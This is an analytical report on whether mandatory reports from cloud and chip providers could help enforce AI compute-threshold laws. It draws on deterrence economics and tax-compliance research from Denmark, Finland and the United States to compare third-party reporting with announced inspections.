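# Mandatory reports by cloud and chip providers as a check on AI compute use

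## Compute thresholds and who could report on them

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computing work. To enforce such a law, a government has to know which developers have exceeded that amount, and for now it learns this mainly from the developers. Other firms also hold evidence, since chip makers know who bought their chips and companies that rent out computing power bill their customers for it. A government could require these firms to report what they sold or rented, much as tax offices require employers to report wages. It could instead tell developers that inspectors may come and check.

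### Compute, chips and data centres

*Compute* is the computing work that AI chips do. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, typically multiplying or adding two numbers. Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs are good, and this takes so many steps that the counts are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros.

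A FLOP count is a total number of operations, and people often confuse it with a speed, FLOP per second. Executive Order 14110, the US order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, included a reporting threshold for chip clusters based on speed, set at 10^20 operations per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A cluster running constantly at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run below their peak speed, so they would take longer.

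AI computation runs on specialised chips called AI accelerators. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), one or more accelerators sit in a single computer, linked computers form a cluster, and a data centre houses the clusters and supplies power and cooling. When the paper was written, training the most advanced ("frontier") models required thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators in the same place. Such a facility costs so much up front that developers often rent compute instead. The customer uses a cloud provider's chips remotely and usually pays by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour). Other companies, including Meta, run data centres mainly for their own use, and that compute is owner-operated rather than rented.

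### Why regulators count it

Legislators worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists, so compute serves as a stand-in. Ansari gives the usual three reasons for choosing compute over data or algorithms. Large training runs need physical facilities that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can use licensing and export controls to keep advanced chips from particular buyers. And computing operations can be counted, so a law can set a threshold.

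Compute is a crude stand-in for capability. Ansari puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at roughly six months, which implies a tenfold rise in about twenty months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, while better algorithms let some capable models stay below it. The question here is whether anyone can tell who has crossed the threshold, not whether legislators set it in the right place.

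### The thresholds and what developers must declare

Four laws with a compute threshold are in force or take effect on 1 January 2027. Ansari gives the European figure. The California figure is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws. The New York figure is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the state's RAISE Act its final form. Illinois closely followed those two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

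| Law | Threshold | Takes effect | What the developer files about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025, for duties on general-purpose models | Notice to the European Commission that a model meets the line |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | Public report on each new model it deploys; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Much the same documents; large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state |
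| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Similar documents and a disclosure statement, plus independent audits |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold has "high impact capabilities". The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act makes the developer responsible for notifying the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will.

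California and New York use the same definition almost word for word. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

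Neither state requires developers to declare how much compute they used. California's report on a new model must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. A smaller developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and keeps it in-house must report to the state only if a critical safety incident occurs. New York's disclosure statement covers names, addresses, major owners and three contact persons. The office that receives it may ask for more, including compute, but the statute does not require it to. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers to write a memorandum recording, among other things, their "computing assumptions". That memorandum, which would show whether a developer crossed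 the threshold, stays in the developer's own files.

The penalties for not reporting are modest. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, but the provision does not cover smaller developers. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failing to file the disclosure statement adds $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, or $365,000 over a year. By comparison, Heim and colleagues put the cost of the workloads they have in mind at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. When New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against firms that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

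Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. These audits may catch a firm that ignores its own framework, but they are a poor way to find a firm that never came forward, because auditors examine developers that have already accepted that the law applies to them.

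These rules all rely on self-reporting, and the checks on it are weak. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US federal government and the UK had an independent technical means of verifying that a reported figure is accurate or that developers have disclosed the relevant training runs. California's legislators seem to have noticed the problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a state agency must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, one factor the agency must weigh is "external verifiability", meaning whether parties other than the developer can establish that the law covers a given model. This factor may inform a future amendment, but it gives nobody the power to collect records now.

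### Three parties with records of their own

*Chip providers* make or sell AI chips, or the servers that contain them. Their sales records show how many chips of each type each buyer bought. US export rules, the latest of them from November 2026, depend on what a chip can do and who will receive it, so sellers of advanced chips have legal as well as commercial reasons to keep such records. From these records, the authority can learn how much computing capacity a buyer acquired, but not whether the buyer used it to train one very large model, used it to train fifty small ones or left the chips unused.

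*Cloud providers* see much more. According to Ansari, they already collect data on hardware configuration, chip-hours, accelerator type, the network layout between chips, power draw and bandwidth use. They need these data for billing, improving their services and catching fraud. Someone with these records could estimate the FLOP used, with some error. The main weakness is that each provider sees only its own customers, and none sees chips that a developer runs on its own premises.

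That leaves the *developer's own data-centre staff*, who know what ran on owner-operated chips because they kept it running. They are independent of the firm only in that they can decide to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower programmes and interviews with personnel among the few verification methods that need no new technology. It also calls the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, since it depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are. SB 53's special protections go to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which fits a safety researcher better than a data-centre technician. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

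Reports by compute providers are a weaker check on developers that own and operate their compute. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its use "internal", and they count firms that supply compute only to themselves as providers. Including these firms in the legal scope is sensible, but when the provider and the developer are the same company, that company is reporting on itself, and the only outside record is the chip seller's.

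### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues made the case for giving providers legal duties in AI regulation. They compare them to banks, which must identify customers and look out for illicit money, and to airlines, which must check passengers and sometimes refuse them boarding. They propose four roles:

- As a **securer**, the provider protects models, data and trade secrets against theft, with locks and guards as well as network defences.
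- As a **record keeper**, it collects and retains information on who its customers are and how much compute they use.
- As a **verifier**, it actively checks identities and activities: whether the customer is who it claims to be, and whether the work on the chips matches what the customer declared.
- As an **enforcer**, it cuts off or limits a customer that breaks the rules, for example by withholding compute until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run.

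They judge, plausibly, that providers could do some of these tasks in 2024 but not others. They rate both record keeping, which providers already do, and shutting off a customer's account as highly feasible. They think providers can likely tell large-scale training from other work and estimate how many operations it used. Providers could not check what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code or data.

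They treat reporting as separate from all four roles. A provider may keep excellent records and send nothing to the authorities until it receives a warrant. In one of their examples, a regulator sees credible evidence that someone has trained a sophisticated model and asks providers to check whether the developer complied. They aptly liken this to a selective tax audit. This arrangement is limited because the regulator must first suspect someone, whereas routine reports would reach it regardless of suspicion.

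### The question: reports or announced monitoring

Here, a *third-party report* is a record of a developer's transaction that the other party, such as a chip seller or cloud provider, sends to the authority. *Announced monitoring* means audits or inspections that the authority has told the developer may or will happen, though the developer need not know the date or place.

Reports from cloud and chip providers are meant to catch two kinds of evasion. Baker and colleagues, writing about agreements between states, distinguish checking the compute use that a party has declared from making sure there is no undeclared use. Under the California and New York laws, undeclared use is the larger problem, because a developer has no compute figure to falsify and evades by not presenting itself as a frontier developer. New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, so an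 authority with cloud records could check whether the heaviest users of compute are on it. A missing name would not prove a breach, because the customer might have trained several smaller models or spent the chip-hours running finished models for the public. But it would give the authority a reason to ask, and the developer would have to answer knowing that the authority already had the provider's figures.

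The question is then which of the two, for the same public effort, leaves fewer developers above a compute threshold undeclared when their declarations fall due. Public effort means the authority's money and staff. Providers also bear costs when they prepare reports, as do developers when they host inspectors, but those costs should be counted separately. The timing matters because the duties attach to training and deployment. If the authority discovers a developer a year after release, the public has already gone a year without the safeguards.

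Counting this way separates deterrence, where a developer doesn't commit a breach because it expects hiding to fail, from detection, where the breach happens and somebody finds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers cross a threshold. Under one scheme, nine declare and one hides, and the authority never finds it. Under another, six declare and four hide, and inspectors find all four. The second scheme has the better detection record, but it left four developers undeclared when it mattered, compared with one under the first. Secret inspections might also find those four, but they could not have deterred them, because the developers would not have known about the inspections. Similarly, a cloud provider's report can't deter a customer who doesn't know the provider files one.

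## How a third-party report deters evasion

A developer deciding whether to declare a training run will compare what it gains by hiding the run with what it loses if the authority finds out. Economists have modelled this kind of decision since the 1960s, mostly for crime and tax, and the model applies to compute thresholds with few changes. It explains why a cloud provider's report can deter evasion more than the prospect of an inspection, and when that advantage disappears.

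### The basic model

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, in which a person offends if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders may have the same motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose. *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) applies the idea to a taxpayer who decides how much income to report, knowing that the tax office may audit the return and penalise cheating.

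For a developer that either declares or stays silent, three quantities are enough. G is the gain from evading, such as the cost of the safety work it avoids and the value of an earlier release. F is the penalty, and p is the probability that the authority detects the breach. Assume for now that a developer that the authority catches loses the gain, because it has to do the work after all, and pays the penalty on top. It then keeps G with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. Evasion pays on average when

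(1 − p)G > pF, which is the same as p < G/(G + F).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is one half if the penalty equals the gain, and one tenth if the penalty is nine times the gain. F should include all the developer's losses from detection, such as the fine, customers who leave, and the loss of its account with a cloud provider.

### What changes when someone else reports

Tax offices audit few people and impose fairly modest penalties, so this model seems to imply that most taxpayers would gain by cheating, yet most of them comply. Some researchers concluded that guilt, patriotism or social norms must explain this. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) offers a simpler explanation: the audit rate is a poor measure of the chance of detection. If an employer has reported a salary and the employee leaves it off their return, the tax office's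 computer will detect the omission without an audit, so the chance of detection is higher than the audit rate. For income that only the taxpayer knows about, the chance is lower than the audit rate, because an auditor may find nothing.

They therefore let p depend on whether a third party has also reported the income. For income that a third party has reported, p is close to 1, provided the taxpayer and the third party don't collude, and for other income it is very low. A taxpayer will first hide the income that is hardest to detect, so the best strategy is to declare what others have reported and hide a good part of the rest. Their audits in Denmark confirmed this pattern.

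Taxpayers can also choose how much to hide, and this adds a second term to the formula. Let θ be the penalty per dollar of evaded tax, and let ε be the percentage by which the chance of detection rises when the taxpayer hides 1% more. Hiding another dollar then pays as long as

p < 1/(1 + θ) × 1/(1 + ε).

The first factor is the break-even probability from before, since F is now θ times G. The second lowers it, because one more hidden dollar can lead the tax office to all the dollars hidden before it. With a penalty equal to the evaded tax (θ = 1), the first factor is 50%. If ε is 9, the second cuts this to 5%. Similarly, a developer that secretly trains a model on its own chips and runs short of capacity could expose the whole run by renting the last tenth of its compute from a provider that reports.

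Where reports work well, the authority may catch few people, because those it would have caught do not try to evade, and the remaining evaders act where detection is unlikely. A low number of catches therefore does not show that the reports are failing.

### A worked example

Suppose evasion gains a developer $50 million and the penalty is $450 million. The break-even probability is then 50/(50 + 450), or 10%.

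Suppose first that the authority relies on inspections. It inspects a random 5% of developers, and its inspectors find 80% of the breaches at the firms they visit. The chance of detection, p, is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Evasion pays an average of 0.96 × $50 million − 0.04 × $450 million = $30 million, so the developer evades.

Now suppose the authority relies on reports from cloud providers. To catch an evasion, the provider has to file an accurate report, the authority has to notice that the developer made no matching declaration, and somebody has to follow up and establish the breach. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the one before it did, the probability of catching the evasion, p, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Evasion would now lose the developer about $315 million on average, so the developer declares.

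The gap is large because inspectors reach only one developer in twenty, while a provider can report on every customer. But the comparison slightly overstates the advantage of reports. This developer is better off declaring once the chance of detection reaches 10%, and the authority could achieve that by inspecting 12.5% of developers instead of 5%. That may not require many visits, since there are only a handful of frontier developers. The extra probability from reports is useful mainly as a margin for error, because nobody outside the firm knows its gain from evasion, G. With the same $450 million penalty, a 10% chance of detection would deter gains only up to $50 million, while a 73% chance would deter gains up to about $1.2 billion.

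Third-party reports also cost less than audits. *Open letter by Joel Slemrod* points out that a tax authority has to hire more auditors to audit more people, but it can often use third-party records that somebody already collects for another reason. Cloud billing data are records of this kind.

Follow-up still takes staff, and p is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a low probability at any one step keeps p low. If filing and matching work as before but officials pursue only one mismatch in ten, p falls to about 8% and evasion becomes profitable again, by roughly $10 million. In this example, the authority has to follow up at least one mismatch in eight to deter evasion.

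### The evader chooses the route

The 73% applies only when someone reports the use of the chips a developer trains on. If the developer can instead use its own data centre, or rent from a provider that the reporting rule does not cover, the authority must again rely on its inspections alone. Then p returns to 4%, and evasion is again worth $30 million on average. The reports deter this developer only if the unreported route costs over $30 million more than the reported one.

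More generally, the developer can work out (1 − p)G − pF − c for each available route, where c is the extra cost of taking that route, and evade by the one with the highest value. Reports deter the developer only if this value is negative for every route. Becker's model already allowed for this kind of switching, because the number of offences of one type depends partly on the chances of conviction and the punishments for competing offences.

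Average coverage overstates deterrence because developers choose which chips they use. If providers report 90% of the chip-hours that developers could use, the average probability of detection is 0.9 × 73% plus 0.1 × 4%, or about 66%. A developer assigned chips at random would then expect to lose $280 million by evading, but one with access to the unreported 10% faces a detection probability of 4%.

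Wages differ from compute because an employee can't easily move a salary to somewhere without reports. If employers and banks report 95% of all income, at most 5% can go missing without the tax office noticing. With compute, a developer may be able to move an entire training run into the unreported 5%. A single unreported cluster could be enough for a run above the threshold if it is large, while a thousand small ones in different places might be fairly harmless.

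The extra cost c varies widely between developers. A company that owns its data centres would train there anyway, so its c is zero and reports on rentals don't affect it. To avoid being reported, a start-up that rents everything would have to build a facility or find an unreported one. Building a frontier-scale facility would probably cost far more than $30 million, but renting from a provider abroad might cost much less. Reports on rentals alone would therefore deter some developers that depend on renting and hardly any that own their chips.

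Switching to unreported clusters has some limits. Their capacity is finite, and if several developers want the same cluster, its price will rise. A large customer whose reported use suddenly drops may also be asked where the work went. Neither limit constrains a developer that has always trained on its own chips.

### When the penalty is too low

The $450 million penalty is far larger than any in the state laws, such as California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The table repeats the example with a $1 million penalty and leaves out any other losses that detection would bring.

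| Penalty | Break-even probability | Average result of evading, inspections only (p = 4%) | Average result of evading, with reports (p = 73%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million | 10% | gains $30 million | loses $315 million |
| $1 million | 98% | gains $48 million | gains $13 million |

With the low penalty, neither tool works. To reach 98%, each of the three reporting steps would have to succeed more than 99% of the time, which no real office will manage. The example also assumes that the developer loses the gain when caught, but if detection comes after it has released its model and won customers, it may keep most of that gain. If it keeps all of it and pays $1 million, evasion is worth at least $49 million even when detection is certain.

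Even with a small fine, reports still deter larger gains than inspections do. With a penalty of $1 million, and again assuming that detection wipes out the gain, a 73% chance of detection deters gains of up to $2.7 million, while a 4% chance deters gains only up to about $42,000. Reports backed by the present Californian fine might be enough to deter a developer that would save little by staying quiet, such as the cost of a few documents, but they would not deter one that expects to gain tens of millions of dollars from an earlier release.

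A legislature could raise the penalty instead of improving detection. Becker showed that this can look like the cheapest policy. If offenders care only about the average penalty they face, the authority can catch very few of them, spend less on enforcement and make up for it with very heavy punishments. In the example, if inspections had a 4% chance of catching the developer, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion to deter it. With reports, a penalty of about $19 million would be enough.

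A firm can't pay more than it has, which limits the deterrent effect of the larger figure. A start-up with assets of $100 million risks at most $100 million, whatever the statute allows, so its break-even probability of detection is 50/150, or 33%. Reports with a 73% chance of detection would still deter it, but the authority would have to inspect about 42% of developers to do the same by visits alone. Heavy fines may be even less effective against start-ups close to failure, since they have little left to lose. Raising the chance of detection is likely to deter them more than raising the fine.

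### What the developer has to know

The p in these sums is the developer's own estimate. If the true chance of being caught is 73% but the developer believes it is 4%, it will evade, and the authority will probably catch it but will not have deterred it. A developer that wrongly believes the authority checks everything will declare. The authority can benefit from this false reputation, but probably not for long, because developers will notice if nobody ever asks about a mismatch.

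A randomised trial in Finland gives some idea of how much knowledge matters. Finnish landlords have to declare their own rental income, and third parties do not routinely report it. Eerola, Kosonen and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Compliance in the Rental Housing Market*, combined two government registers to find flats whose occupants did not own them. The owners of these flats were the potential landlords. In April 2016, just before the tax returns went out, the tax administration sent about 45,000 of them one of four letters:

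- a neutral reminder to file a return
- instructions on how to declare rent
- a warning of stricter enforcement
- the same kind of warning, with a mention that the tax office would use third-party data on who owns which flat

About 75% of potential landlords declared some rent to begin with. Compared with no letter, the general warning raised this share by 1.8 percentage points, and the warning that mentioned third-party data raised it by 3.0 points. The difference between the two warnings was clearer among those who had declared no rent the year before, only 15% of whom would otherwise have declared any. For them, the general warning added 4.6 points and the one that mentioned third-party data 8.6. The standard errors on these two figures are about one point each, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

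The registers existed before the letters went out, and the tax office carried out the stricter checks only afterwards, in the summer, so the landlords were responding to what the letters told them. Fear of detection explains only part of the response. Among landlords who had not previously declared rent, the plain instructions added 6.4 points, more than the general warning did, which suggests that some of them hadn't known how to declare rent or that they had to.

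Used-car imports into Finland provide a second, weaker piece of evidence. Importers overstated the mileage to reduce the tax, and later vehicle inspections recorded the true reading. For *Missing Miles*, Harju, Kosonen and Slemrod (2019) told a random group of potential importers about a programme of such inspections. They cautiously interpret the results as suggesting that third-party reporting reduces evasion.

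Small landlords had few ways to escape the register. In a later version of the rental study, Eerola and colleagues found no evidence that the letters affected what people bought and sold, so landlords seem to have declared the rent and kept their flats. An AI developer that learns of a new report, by contrast, may look for chips that nobody reports on. Announcing the rule therefore deters some developers and prompts others to switch to unreported chips.

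Frontier developers employ lawyers who will read a reporting rule when it passes, so they will know that the provider files a report. But they may doubt that anyone at the authority compares it with anything. Tax offices in Denmark and Finland address this doubt by sending each taxpayer a return already filled in with what third parties have reported, which the taxpayer corrects before the deadline. An authority that received cloud reports could likewise send each large customer a statement of its reported chip-hours before the customer's declaration is due. The developer would then know what the authority has before deciding whether to declare.

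## What income tax research shows about reports and audits

The worked example used invented chances of detection. Tax offices have better evidence because they have audited people at random, warned randomly chosen groups that an audit was coming, and begun collecting new kinds of reports. This research tests both reports and announced audits on people who could gain money by hiding something.

### The Danish experiment

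Kleven and colleagues ran their study with SKAT, the Danish tax agency. SKAT sampled 25,020 employees (a category that included pensioners and the unemployed) and 17,764 self-employed people, and randomly divided them into two roughly equal groups. It audited every item on one group's returns for 2006. It did not audit the other group, even when its computers flagged a return that an examiner would normally have looked at.

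Nobody in the sample knew about the audits when they filed, and SKAT, the Danish tax agency, did not tell the people it audited that they were part of a study. Those people could reasonably conclude that the agency was watching them. US tax officials ran random audits for decades but told people they had been selected at random, so an audit gave them little reason to expect another. The Danish audits were expensive, taking up 21% of SKAT's audit spending in 2007 to cover just under 20,000 people.

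The following spring, SKAT sent letters to some of the employees, leaving out the self-employed because including them was impractical. A third of the employees in each group got a letter saying that SKAT would certainly audit their next return. Another third were told that it would audit half of the people in their group, and the rest got no letter. The letters went out a month before the filing deadline and reminded people that they could still change their returns. SKAT then carried out the audits it had announced, though less thoroughly than the year before.

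The percentages and amounts below come from the study's 2010 working paper. In the abstract of the 2011 *Econometrica* article, Kleven and colleagues give no percentages, but they describe evasion as "close to zero" for income that third parties report and "substantial" for income that only the taxpayer reports. This agrees with the 2010 figures.

### Evasion with and without a report

The table gives averages per taxpayer, weighted to represent all Danish filers. At the time, a US dollar was worth about 5.2 kroner.

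| | Income that a third party reported | Income that only the taxpayer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Declared net income | 195,969 kroner | 10,069 kroner |
| Underreporting that auditors found | 536 kroner | 3,719 kroner |
| Evasion rate | 0.3% | 37% |

Third parties reported 95% of all net income. The remaining 5% accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors found.

The 37% is a share of net income, which is what remains after subtracting losses and deductions. Danes declared an average of about 20,000 kroner of positive self-reported income, and losses and deductions reduced that by about 10,000 kroner. Dividing evasion by this smaller amount raises the rate. For positive income alone, Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate at 15.8% without a report and 0.2% with one. The first rate is still more than sixty times the second, and the true gap is probably wider, since auditors can miss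 income that left no trace.

The 0.3% counts only income that a third party reported and the taxpayer left out. Suppose a worker earns 300,000 kroner, the employer reports 250,000, and the worker declares the same 250,000. If an auditor finds the missing 50,000, it counts as evasion of self-reported income, so false or missing reports do not raise the 0.3%. Researchers in Norway have audited employers to study such reporting failures directly. For compute, a similarly low figure would mean that developers rarely contradict their cloud provider's report, but it would not cover data centres whose owners file no report.

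Danish taxpayers complied on income reported by third parties, even though the tax agency, SKAT, seldom imposed fines. It is hard to tell fraud from an honest mistake. SKAT didn't need heavy fines, because it billed taxpayers for the tax on any reported salary they left out. A compute authority that discovers a model only after its release can't take back the developer's gain as easily.

### What audits did to later returns

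An audit may also deter the person audited from evading again, and random assignment lets researchers isolate this effect. Kleven and colleagues found that the audited group's declared net income rose by 2,554 kroner more per person from one year to the next than the unaudited group's. This was 45% of the undeclared income that the auditors had found. For every 100 kroner of tax that the audits added to people's bills, those people declared about 55 kroner more tax the following year.

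Self-reported income made up 2,322 kroner of the extra income, which was nearly all of it. Income that third parties reported rose by only 232 kroner more in the audited group, with a standard error of 691, so the effect could easily be zero. The model predicts this because a third-party report already makes detection almost certain, so an audit adds little.

An authority that judges audits only by what they find would therefore undervalue them. But the Danish study followed people for only one year, and it compared audited people with unaudited ones, so it couldn't show whether word of the audits also made other taxpayers more careful. A compute audit that uncovers an undeclared training run comes too late for that run, but it may well persuade the developer to declare its next model. Other developers would probably hear about the audit, because the industry has only a handful of large firms,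 and it may persuade them too.

### What announced audits did

The letters are closer to announced monitoring because people learned about the audit while they could still change their returns. SKAT had already sent out pre-filled returns, so the researchers measured how many people then changed them.

Among employees who got no letter, 13.4% changed their reported net income. Getting a letter added 1.5 percentage points to the share who raised it and had almost no effect on the share who lowered it. A letter announcing a 50% chance of an audit added 1.0 point to the share who raised it, and one announcing a certain audit added 2.0 points. The response doubled when the stated chance doubled, which fits the model.

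Still, the promise of a certain audit made only about one employee in fifty raise their declared income. There are several possible reasons:

- Most employees had little to correct, because third parties had already reported nearly all of their income.
- Taxpayers may have known that an examiner with no outside record can come away with nothing.
- The result counts people rather than money. Amounts varied too much for the researchers to measure the effect on them precisely, so a few large corrections could be hidden in the small percentage.

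SKAT also sent no letters to the self-employed, who had the most income that it couldn't see. The small response is therefore weak evidence about how a warning would affect someone with a lot to hide. A developer concealing a frontier model is much more like that person than like a typical Danish employee.

Kleven and colleagues suggest that the letters had less effect on people who had just been audited, since they already expected to be checked. Their figures support this only weakly. The letters raised the share of people making any change to net income by 2.4 percentage points in the unaudited group and 0.9 points in the audited group, but they raised the share making upward changes by about 1.5 points in both groups.

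Other trials point to effects of similar size. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2020) pooled about a thousand estimates from more than 40 randomised trials of messages to taxpayers. Messages about audits and penalties raised the probability of compliance by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than appeals to morality or civic duty, and the effect didn't last long. Appeals to morality had no effect on average. Laboratory games, in which players, mostly students, report income and risk fines, also tend to show small effects when audit rates and penalties are realistic.

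Rich taxpayers may respond differently to audit warnings. Kleven and colleagues discuss a trial that Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian ran in Minnesota with about 1,700 taxpayers. Those with the highest incomes reported less income after a warning that an audit was coming, although the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions. But large AI developers, like rich taxpayers, have lawyers and accountants, so it would be unwise to assume they would respond to a warning as an ordinary employee does.

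The lesson from the letters is that announcing an inspection deters little if the inspector is unlikely to find anything. The letters don't show that announced monitoring is weak in general. A letter is a cheap way to raise the perceived chance of an audit, but it doesn't make the auditor more skilled. An inspector who could read a data centre's logs might be far more likely to find a large training run than a Danish examiner was to find undeclared cash.

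### Reducing the gain from evasion

A government could make evasion less profitable, for example by lowering tax rates, instead of raising the chance of detection. To see how much this matters, Kleven and colleagues studied self-employed people in Denmark with incomes near the threshold for the top tax rate, which was 318,700 kroner in 2006. Almost five times as many of them declared incomes right around the threshold as in the ranges next to it.

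Some taxpayers just below the threshold had hidden income to stay there, while others had arranged their affairs legally or earned less. Audits helped separate these groups, because a person who had hidden income moved away from the threshold once an auditor corrected the return. Evasion that auditors could detect explained about a third of the response to the threshold. The rest was legal or was evasion that the auditors missed. Similarly, if many AI models turned out to have used just under 10^26 FLOP, some of their developers might be hiding compute, but others might have legally stopped early to avoid the duties.

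The researchers conclude that tax rates have only a small effect on evasion and that enforcement reduces it much more. This conclusion may not carry over to compute. A tax penalty usually grows with the evaded tax, so a higher rate raises both the gain from hiding a krone and the penalty for it. California's maximum fine stays the same however much safety work a developer avoids. Making that work cheaper would reduce the gain from evasion and leave the fine unchanged, so it might deter more evasion than lower tax rates do.

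### What the experiment does not prove

SKAT assigned audits and letters at random, so the differences between those groups are good estimates of their effects. It did not assign third-party reporting at random. Employers report wages because the law requires it, while much business income has no third party to report it. The 0.3% and 37% figures therefore come from different kinds of income, which often belong to different people.

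People who want to hide income may choose to work for themselves. If so, some of them would evade even if a third party reported everything. Business income is also harder to calculate than a salary, so some of what auditors called underreporting may have been honest error.

Clients had reported about 11% of self-employed people's business income to SKAT. Kleven and colleagues found an evasion rate of 0.9% on that part and 11.6% on the rest. Self-employed people as a group were therefore quite honest about the income SKAT could see, which is hard to explain by their character alone. However, the jobs that clients reported may have differed in other ways from those they didn't, and the 0.9% figure is based on small amounts of income.

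Withholding is a more serious complication. Danish employers deduct tax from wages before paying them, so an employee who leaves a salary off a tax return has already paid most of the tax on it. The evasion rate was 0.2% where third parties both reported income and withheld tax, and 2.1% where they only reported it. The researchers rightly stress that both rates are low, but the second is more than ten times the first. For compute, 2.1% is the better comparison, because a cloud provider that only files reports withholds nothing. The closest equivalent to withholding would be the enforcer role that Heim and colleagues describe, in which the provider can refuse to supply compute.

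The researchers also tested whether personal characteristics could explain who evaded. Age, sex, church membership, home ownership, firm size and similar factors explained about 2% of the variation in whether auditors corrected a return. The presence and size of self-reported income, together with SKAT's computer flags, explained about 17%, and adding the personal characteristics barely increased that figure. Part of this difference is to be expected, since auditors have little to correct on the return of someone with no self-reported income. But the comparison makes it harder to believe that social norms are the main reason Danes comply.

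Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that reporting was not randomly assigned and that causal claims need caution. But they think it implausible that reporting has no causal effect, and the evidence on the self-employed supports them. Their conclusion that tax authorities should spend money on third-party reporting rather than traditional audits has weaker support. They knew what share of SKAT's audit resources the experiment used but did not measure what reporting cost the tax office, employers or banks. Their conclusion is a reasonable guess for wages, which employers record anyway, and a less certain one for income that nobody yet tracks.

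### Misreporting in the United States

American figures show the same pattern. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that in 2014–2016 people misreported 1% of income with both substantial third-party reporting and withholding, such as wages, according to *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, an analysis by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. For income with little or no reporting, the IRS estimate was 55%. The IRS also finds that compliance is higher with reporting, and higher still with withholding too, as in Denmark.

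These are still the latest rates based on audits. The IRS has since published figures for 2022, but it calculated most of them by assuming that people complied as they had in 2014–2016, according to its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024). On that assumption, individuals underreported enough income in 2022 to avoid $381 billion in tax. Income with little or no reporting accounted for $179 billion (47%) of this, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. Because of the assumption, the 2022 figures can't show whether any reporting rule introduced after 2016 worked.

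The 55% is not directly comparable with the Danish 37%, because the IRS adds an estimate of the income that its auditors missed, while the Danish figure includes only what auditors found. Americans may evade more than Danes, but comparing these two numbers doesn't show that.

The IRS's methods have two weaknesses that would be worse for compute. The first is that random audits can miss rare but very large evaders. The IRS warns that its sample of people with incomes of $5 million or more is small, and that if a few people in that group do most of the cheating, the sample may include none of them. Frontier AI developers are an even smaller group, and one developer that hides a model could matter more than all the others that comply.

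The other weakness concerns people who file no return. A developer that never declares itself is more like them than like a taxpayer who leaves out one item. The IRS can use third-party reports to estimate the income of individuals who did not file on time, but it has no reliable way to estimate how much tax is missing from corporations that file nothing. Third-party reports are especially valuable for dealing with non-filers, because they can reveal people who would otherwise not appear in the tax authority's records.

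### When governments introduced or used new reports

The studies so far compare income that third parties report with income that they don't. Better evidence comes from cases where a government began to collect or use these reports, because researchers can see how taxpayers in the same kind of business react to the change.

In 2011 the United States began requiring payment companies to report on Form 1099-K how much each business received through credit cards and other electronic payments. *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) examines the effect on people who run their own businesses. The form shows electronic sales but not cash sales or expenses. The researchers focused on businesses that declared total sales equal to the amount on the form or slightly above it. Some of these may have had almost no cash customers,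 but others had probably raised their declared sales just enough to match what the IRS knew.

These businesses declared up to 24% more sales because of the form. They also declared higher expenses, so their taxable profits rose far less than their sales. The IRS didn't choose at random which businesses the form would cover, so the size of the effect is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial.

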